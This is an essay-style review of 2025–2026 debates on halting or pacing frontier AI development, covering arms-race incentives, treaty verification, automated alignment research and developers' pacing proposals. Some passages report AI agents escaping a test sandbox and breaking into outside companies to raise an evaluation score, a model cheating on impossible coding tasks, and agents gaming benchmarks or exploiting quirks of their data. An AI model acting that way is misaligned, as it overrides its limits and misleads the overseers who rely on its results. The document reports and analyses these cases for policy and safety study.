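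How much the objection matters depends on the type of restraint. Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by one actor from restraint by several. A single leader can "burn a lead" by using its advantage to do safety work and moving on before anyone overtakes it, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Several actors can slow down together through regulation within a country, an international agreement, or pressure from one country on another.

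The objection is strong against dropping out of the race and weaker against using up a lead on safety work, though a six-month lead allows only six months of extra work. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher similarly argued that some plans to stay ahead of China leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. A joint halt avoids the objection if the rival actually takes part.

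Carlsmith illustrates the rival's incentives with an example of two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If the other country does, it is 60 percent. If neither rushes, it is 10 percent, and the world that follows is somewhere between what each side wants. As in Grace's arms race, it is better to rush if the other country is rushing. But if the other country is waiting, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may do better to wait too.

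Whether a government should rush or wait depends on how bad it would be to live in a world the rival leads. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to the government, a world it leads is worth 1, and a world the rival leads is worth *v*. If the other country waits, rushing is worth 0.5. If both wait, and the value of the resulting world is halfway between 1 and *v*, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Waiting is then better whenever *v* is above 0.11, so only a government that considers the rival's rule almost as bad as extinction should rush. But if the risk from rushing is 20 percent instead of 50, *v* has to be above 0.78, and a government with an ordinary dislike of its rival would rush. People who think advanced AI is fairly safe therefore have much more reason to worry about authoritarian rivals.

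Supporters of a treaty answer first that each country could check that the other was complying. Most AI chips depend on a few companies, such as the chip maker TSMC and its equipment supplier ASML. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

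Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the US and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, argues that covert projects could not keep pace with the rest. This is less certain over a longer period. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, then in about four years the missing 1.5 percent of chips could do what the whole stock can do today. That need would probably fall more slowly during a halt, but it still looks as if chip inspections would work for years rather than decades.

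Slowing the leading AI company would also slow its followers, because they learn a great deal from it. A commenter on *AI 2040* points out that Google gave away the transformer, which OpenAI and Anthropic then built on, and argues that most technical progress spreads this way. If the leader stopped making discoveries, its rivals might still catch up within six months, but to go further they would have to make the next advances themselves.

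This is a good reason not to assume that rivals would continue at their old speed, but it doesn't show that they would stop. The commenter also concedes that if the US tried to keep its knowledge from other countries, they might invest more in their own research. A unilateral halt could have the same effect if a rival saw it as a chance to take the lead.

An AI system that nobody can control threatens the country that built it as well as everyone else. Abecassis, one of the treaty's authors, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and notes that former enemies have formed such coalitions against an urgent common threat.

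The comparison holds only if both governments see the threat. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore suggests building up to the treaty in steps. The two governments would first promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then tell each other about major training runs, and later negotiate limits on those runs.

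The danger is also not fully shared if one rival learns to control superintelligence, because that rival would have an enormous advantage. Scher and colleagues reply that, on the current path, control could end up with one to ten people at a private company, which is itself a threat to democracy. That is a reason to fear winning the race, but some people will still fear losing it more. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit that there is a tradeoff here.

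A joint halt could also expose the leading country's secrets. A company can show its methods to a neutral regulator in its own country without revealing them to competitors, but in an international arrangement, the officials who judge whether a new model is safe may pass on what they learn to a rival government. The treaty partly avoids this problem during the halt, because inspectors would examine only modest training runs that use approved methods. The problem would return when someone wanted approval to build a more capable model, because inspectors would need to understand the newest methods to judge the risk.

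Carlsmith also worries that international restraint will concentrate power, especially if one country or joint project controls all advanced AI. But Carlsmith concludes that restraint is worth serious effort, and that limited or temporary success could help a lot. A large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, Carlsmith argues, and the first few years would be the most useful for alignment research. This argument supports temporary, adjustable restraint. Carlsmith also wants alignment research on real AI systems to continue, and disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety work to campaign for a ban.

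### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new algorithm. Inspectors would therefore have to watch researchers as well as data centres.

The draft would have each government set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do the restricted work, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in a permitted training run, that would also be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

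Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because frontier AI development depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the few hundred would help most against research that depends on rare experience, and less against a new approach from someone unknown to inspectors.

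Carlsmith finds a ban within one country much easier to imagine than a ban between rivals. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, and most people obey. But under a ban between rivals, a state may itself run a secret project, as the Soviet Union did when it maintained a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban. Carlsmith also fears that the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research everywhere would itself be dangerous.

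Limits on compute would help enforce limits on research, because many ideas can be tested only in large experiments. Another commenter on *AI 2040* guesses that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If that is roughly right, chip inspections would slow most secret research even when it went undetected. The remaining 10 percent could still include an important discovery, and a government that expected its rival to keep looking for one would have a reason to do the same.

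Stronger AI makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could stay in use because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that this could change, and that inspectors would then have to monitor what people used models for. By 2026, Claude was leading part of Anthropic's research. Inspectors would learn little from interviewing human researchers about work that a model did on permitted chips, so a treaty signed now would need much more intrusive checks on the everyday use of AI.

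Some people would make research open instead of banning it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports opening research to inspection under a US-China agreement, so that both countries could learn which work is dangerous and stop doing it. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would also make the ideas public. Officials would then only have to detect undisclosed work, which may be easier than deciding whether each disclosed project is legal. But publishing a dangerous discovery would make it available to everyone, including people outside the agreement.

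The commenter who described how ideas spread therefore favored restricting publication and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The first commenter agreed and defended the restrictions only as a way to gain time.

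## 2025 and 2026: whether safety research needs stronger models

A halt that everyone obeyed might still fail if some safety problems appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, because researchers could not finish the work that is supposed to end the halt. People who raise this objection usually argue that stronger models are more useful to study and may also be better at doing research.

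### The objection before 2026

*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, argued that nobody could do much useful safety research without knowing what advanced AI would look like. Researchers could not study language models until capability researchers built them. Even InstructGPT's confident nonsense gave researchers a mild form of deception to study.

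One commenter compared AI to an engine, arguing that capability researchers mostly try a new design and see how well it runs, which teaches them much less than opening it up and measuring what happens inside. Another commenter compared two schedules using made-up numbers. In the first, researchers have ten years to work on the problem, but the kind of system that will become dangerous is available only in the last two. In the second, they have six years, with that kind of system available throughout. If a year with the right kind of system is worth *k* years without it, the longer schedule is worth 8 + 2*k* and the shorter one 6*k*, so the shorter one is better when *k* is above 2.

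This was a reasonable argument for hurrying if language models were not yet the right kind of system to study. But if dangerous AI will resemble today's models, researchers already have the right kind, and a halt would give them more years to study it.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence, and supports it with four points:

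- The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Debate is one, and another is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how problems and methods change as models grow.
- If large models are dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

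Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A company can therefore study a frontier model without selling it, although someone still has to build the model.

Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which safety turns out to be extremely hard. In that case, it wrote, the right course could be to halt AI progress while everyone works on safety research. This is close to the safety-only proposal. Anthropic warned that signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, so people might not learn in time that they should stop.

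### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In September 2026, Amodei dismissed the idea of a 2023 pause, arguing that nobody could have used the time well. Models at that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared trying to reduce their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

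The comparison is an argument against a halt in 2023 but supports one now. If researchers can learn an almost endless amount from current models, safety research would not run short of material soon after new training stopped. Most of Anthropic's points from 2023 are also weaker objections to a halt now. Models large enough for debate and Constitutional AI exist, and researchers can study the effects of scale with a long series of smaller ones. Only the first point is as strong as before, because some dangers may appear only in systems stronger than any built so far.

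Amodei does not draw this conclusion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and a belief that people can build it safely. These are serious reasons, but they do not include a shortage of models to study.

The bacteria comparison may also be too harsh on the earlier models. Researchers had already used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and had found the copying mechanism that helps transformers learn from their prompts. Biologists also learned a good deal of genetics from bacteria. In 2029 somebody may dismiss the models of 2026 in the same way. People can repeat the objection for every generation of models, so they cannot use it alone to decide when to stop capability work and study the models they have.

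### How racing shortens the time for study

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) address the argument that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is justified because safety research needs frontier models. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. They reply that safety research also depends on being able to hold capability back.

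They use a simple model from Carlsmith. The safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can build or release safely, and safety research raises it. The capability frontier is the level the developer has already reached, and capability research raises it. Development is safe only while the safety range stays above the frontier. Researchers estimate both levels, and someone has to be able to stop development if the frontier is about to pass the safety range.

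A lot of safety research loses its value in a race. Developers can use tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI progress and audits for hidden objectives to find out that their next model would be unsafe, but this does little good if they feel unable to stop.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that AI development goes twice as fast in a race, so each generation of models is replaced in half the time. For example, suppose that researchers will work with four generations before a dangerous one arrives and complete one unit of safety research a month.

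| | Months per generation | Units if research speed is constant | Units if each generation makes research 50 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 12 | 48 | 97.5 |
| Race | 6 | 24 | 48.75 |

Stronger models speed up safety research whether or not developers race, but a race halves the time researchers have with them before something more dangerous replaces them. It therefore also halves the total amount of safety research, so the need for stronger models is a poor reason to hurry. Researchers can keep studying an old model after a new one appears, but this doesn't help much because the time left before the dangerous generation is still half as long.

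With the same numbers, if development stopped completely at the first generation, researchers would work at one unit a month and need 97.5 months, or about eight years, to do the work that takes four years on the slower schedule. But they would finish all of it before anyone built a more capable model. If the 97.5 units include experiments that are impossible on the first generation, however, researchers could never do them during the halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is strong against racing, but it doesn't settle whether a halt would be better than slow progress.

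A long halt also carries risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) divides the danger into step risk, which comes with each gain in capability, and state risk, which builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each level of capability is reached, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risk at each level. If existing models carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe a month, the eight-year halt would carry a total risk of about 9 percent. Better safeguards or less use of the models would lower the monthly figure. State risk therefore favours halting early, while the models that would stay in use are still fairly weak.

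### AI systems as safety researchers

In 2023, OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research. By 2026, researchers could test how close existing models were to doing this.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on training a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

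gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (best possible − weak model)

The best possible score comes from training the strong model on correct answers. If that score were 80 percent and the weak model scored 60 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. The models they studied were tiny by current standards, with half a billion and 4 billion parameters.

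The methods did not transfer as reliably. The best one, found on chat data, recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, while the second-best made coding performance worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect a fault in how they applied it, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

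In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score was zero. The experimenters also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

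For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten kinds, and the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

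In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this same audit, so 65 percent probably overstates how close it came.

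None of this work needed the newest models. Claude Fable 5 already existed when Chen and colleagues did their study, but they used it only to help judge how original the ideas were. A halt would barely affect experiments of this size. Half an hour on one such chip uses about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, thousands of times less than the amount that would require permission under MIRI's draft treaty. However, the experiments needed recent models to act as the researchers. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, a halt in that year would have made these experiments impossible.

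### Checking an AI researcher's work

A computer could calculate the scores in all these experiments. Anthropic chose its problem partly for that reason, but most alignment problems are harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what a test on today's model implies about a more capable one.

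Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose that each of five tests misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time. All five would miss it only 0.03 percent of the time if they fail independently, but up to 20 percent of the time if they share a blind spot. An AI researcher that wrongly treats the tests as independent could report each result correctly and still greatly understate the risk.

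Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to catch in AI research than in human research. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers overlook. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to check for. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Models already cheat often on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks.

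The August study includes a small example of misleading success. Agents that worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, closed 71 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second, similar benchmark and worsened the result on a third. The experimenters discovered the failure by testing the method on these other benchmarks, but researchers may have no such test for a danger that no existing model displays.

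Stronger models would not necessarily solve this problem, because their research would be more complicated and so harder for people to judge. Redwood Research (2026), a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, argues that current models are misaligned in ways that would slow safety research more than other work and make it unsafe to hand that research over to them. If that is right, developers who keep building stronger models in the hope that they will do better research may speed up capability research more than safety research.

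People also still do some of the work better than the agents. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that humans are still pivotal in thinking up new benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help their agents, but people had already chosen the benchmarks. A halt would give people more time to design evaluations and benchmarks.

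### Whether a year or two would be enough

A forum post from 2025, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, quotes what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls a quite optimistic estimate of how much AI could help. It assumes that AI makes safety researchers three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another, which would add eleven years' worth of research to the two calendar years. Greenblatt assumes that delays and other difficulties would halve the benefit, leaving about six extra years.

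The estimate relies on AI becoming much more capable between the two years. If development halted at the first stage, and half the benefit was again lost, each calendar year would produce two years' worth of research. Matching the two years of rapid progress would then take just under four years. On these figures, a halt would slow safety research but not come close to stopping it.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that a year or two would not be enough, even with help from AI. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and it would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Alignment researchers at Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that solving the problem definitively "could easily take many years".

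These are judgments, and nobody can reliably forecast when alignment research will succeed. But these judgments are hard to reconcile with the hope that a short delay would be enough. Amodei's claim is more modest, since a year or two could greatly reduce the risk without making it very small. People who would accept only a very small risk need a longer halt, so they have more reason to ask whether safety research would remain productive that long.

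### Which work could continue during a halt

Some kinds of safety research depend on stronger models much more than others. The table gives a rough division.

| Kind of research | What researchers could do with existing models | Where they might get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out how existing models reach their answers | Ways of thinking that only stronger models have |
| Evaluation | Build better tests for deception, cheating and dangerous skills | Tests for abilities that no model has yet |
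| Training against known misbehaviour | Find methods that work across many models and situations | Misbehaviour that existing models do not show |
| AI control | Monitor and contain agents that attempt sabotage | Agents that can outwit every existing monitor |
| Scalable oversight | Let people or weak models supervise stronger ones | Supervision of systems far beyond any human expert |
| Theory | Develop and criticise ideas, with AI help | Few ways to find out which ideas apply to stronger systems |

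Interpretability research is probably the surest to keep progressing during a long halt, because researchers can re-examine the same model as their tools improve. Theoretical research does not need new models either, but its record is discouraging. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers relied heavily on theory and small experiments, and MIRI, which had concentrated on theory, later turned to policy. Researchers in a halt would have an advantage over those earlier researchers, since they could check their theories against capable models.

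Scalable oversight may depend more on model size, since debate needed far larger models than Christiano had expected. A halt before those models existed would have held back progress on debate, and nobody knows whether some other method also needs larger models than exist today.

Some evidence suggests that safety findings from small models carry over to larger ones. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring developers to release small versions of their frontier models, cites research in which safety methods designed on small models also worked on larger ones. The gains in the August study also carried over, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 did not clearly help. All of these tests used existing models, so they are weaker evidence about a system with abilities that none of those models have.

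Training against known misbehaviour may be the first kind of work that researchers run out of. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas in two days, and a few follow-up audits suggested that mid-ranked methods were already about as good as the top-ranked ones. New benchmarks would provide more work. Some harder failures show up only when an agent works for days, so researchers studying them need time more than a stronger model.

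Several years of productive work therefore looks plausible, particularly in interpretability and evaluation, but nobody has measured how long it would last. During the halt, researchers could keep checking whether the work is still productive by developing a method on an older model, predicting how it would perform on a newer one that already exists, and then running the test. Chen and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to train a system to forecast new alignment failures from the history of earlier models. As long as these predictions often fail, researchers can still learn from existing models.

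If progress did stall, governments could choose something between an endless halt and a return to full speed. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes spreading a year's worth of progress at the 2025 rate over five to ten years, partly because alignment research might stall without more advanced AI. One commenter points out that very little effort has gone into theory so far, and that people could end a pause and increase capability slowly if they got stuck. Another would rather pause in stages, allowing stronger models only after scientists broadly agree that they understand the current ones.

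Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarizes Bostrom's analysis of the best time to launch superintelligence. It reports that a long wait is worthwhile only when safety progresses at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and waiting gains little if it is slow. In a stepwise halt, a long period without useful results would be a reason to consider one slightly stronger model. It would also be a reason for caution, because researchers would know less than they had hoped about what that model might do.

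## Summer and autumn 2026: developers ask for a slower pace

Dario Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, but by September 2026 he and Sam Altman were calling for AI development to slow down. In July, employees of their companies had asked for the means to slow it.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

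The request was narrow. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted tools that governments and companies would use only if a slowdown became necessary. They were concerned with AI research done by AI, which is only part of capability research. They addressed the government, so their employers did not have to change anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

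On the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later reached 1,386. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who now ran Safe Superintelligence. Unlike the signers of the 2023 pause letter, they did not ask companies to stop large training runs, so an executive could sign and still start a larger run.

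The signers' personal comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow down a "deadly race". Sutskever warned that pacing would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Not all 1,386 signers can therefore be counted as supporters of an immediate slowdown.

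OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In the statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

### Amodei's two reasons for slowing down

Pressure on the companies grew over the summer. On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them in a letter to work together on the pace of AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later.

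Amodei's first reason was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He thought that recursive self-improvement could advance faster than people could understand and control the results, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

His second reason was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to improve their score on an evaluation. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

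The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than these, might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. He also refused to treat the problem as OpenAI's alone, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

This forecast assumes that capability will rise quickly while alignment hardly improves. Amodei's first reason makes that more plausible, because automated research may speed up capability more than safety, but one incident cannot establish it. The same two reasons could support a halt, so people who accept both still have to decide whether slower progress would be safe enough.

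### Evaluators, then coordination

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
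2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators' presence does not slow a company down. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of 20 percent of its compute, and evaluators inside a company could solve that problem, though they would still need a precise promise to check.

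The second step may break antitrust law, because it requires competitors to agree to hold back a product. Amodei asked the US government for a waiver. He also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so all three steps together would still fall well short of the safety-only proposal.

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to the post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call as well, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

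Two days later, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would start pacing without waiting for legislation or an antitrust waiver, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run that it expected to increase capability significantly. The change was useful because OpenAI's older safety rules had mainly covered the release of finished models, and its agents had caused the July incident during testing. But a company that writes and judges its own safety cases can still approve every run.

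### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman described to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get all the frontier developers to agree on a common rule.

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct next token (a word or fragment of a word). A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki expects new and possibly surprising abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

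He suggested that developers use this and other measures to agree on a limit, and promise not to pass it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This would be a pause with a condition for ending it, and is the closest OpenAI has come to proposing a halt. But capability research would continue until developers reached the limit, and they had not agreed on what it should be.

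Developers would also have to agree on how to measure the loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.7 per token, while one that splits it into 140 has an average of 0.5 and looks much more capable. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as the developers tested their models on the same text.

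Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining and teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable.

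OpenAI set out its general position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

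Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. Aguirre had given a similar reason for a lasting limit. On this point, OpenAI's position goes further than the safety-only proposal, which would let capability research resume once researchers had solved the safety problems. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of a limit with no number, since developers can keep moving it. Pachocki's measure, despite its problems, would at least give developers something definite to put in an agreement.

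### Amodei's second essay

Also on 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test frontier models.
3. All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
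4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole. By Lifland's account, Amodei prefers blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety to capping research compute.

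The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This would let officials stop capability work, though only case by case.

Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, as a White House accord also recommended. Amodei now added two voluntary measures. Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. It had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said that no security incident had forced the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that the new start date was in January.

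Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. They are measuring different things, since a company that releases a model late can lose customers and fall behind its competitors even if its researchers lose hardly any time.

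In the essay, Amodei also rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", for the reasons already mentioned: authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely.

The first reason is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that China joins and others can verify. The second reason also applies to slowing down, since slower progress delays cures for diseases. Amodei accepts a moderate delay despite this, so the benefits of AI can't be a decisive objection to every delay.

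His third reason is therefore the most important. A halt gains little and gives up a lot if developers can make the risks very small with a moderate slowdown. Otherwise, slowing down may only postpone the disaster. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But the company would have to recognise this in time, and in 2023 it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

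### Google DeepMind, Meta and Chinese developers

Google DeepMind's position looks close to Anthropic's in principle, but with fewer specific commitments. Hassabis expressed cautious support in September, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety and alignment signed the July letter. In a comment on the letter, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, listed Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. A company can support having that ability and still continue at full speed until someone decides to use it.

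Meta's chief AI scientist, a vice president of AI research and its director of alignment and risk also signed the letter. Its comments were personal and not necessarily the views of any company, so these signatures are better evidence of concern among senior staff than of company policy.

Chinese developers had no direct part in either plan. The July letter was a request to the US government, and Amodei's third step would reach Chinese companies through talks between governments. American companies could therefore begin a slowdown without Chinese companies, but how long it could last would depend partly on how quickly the Chinese companies caught up.

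The main positions compare with the safety-only proposal as follows:

| Developer | What it had accepted or proposed by early December | Capability research | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators, a 14-day waiting period, a six-week training delay and new laws | Continues, without the newest model for 14 days | Continue |
| OpenAI | Evaluators, safety cases before large training runs and common limits | Continues up to a limit that developers have yet to agree on | Continue |
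| Google DeepMind | Cautious support for pacing from its chief executive | Continues | Continue |
| Meta | Signatures from senior staff for developing pacing tools | Continues | Continue |

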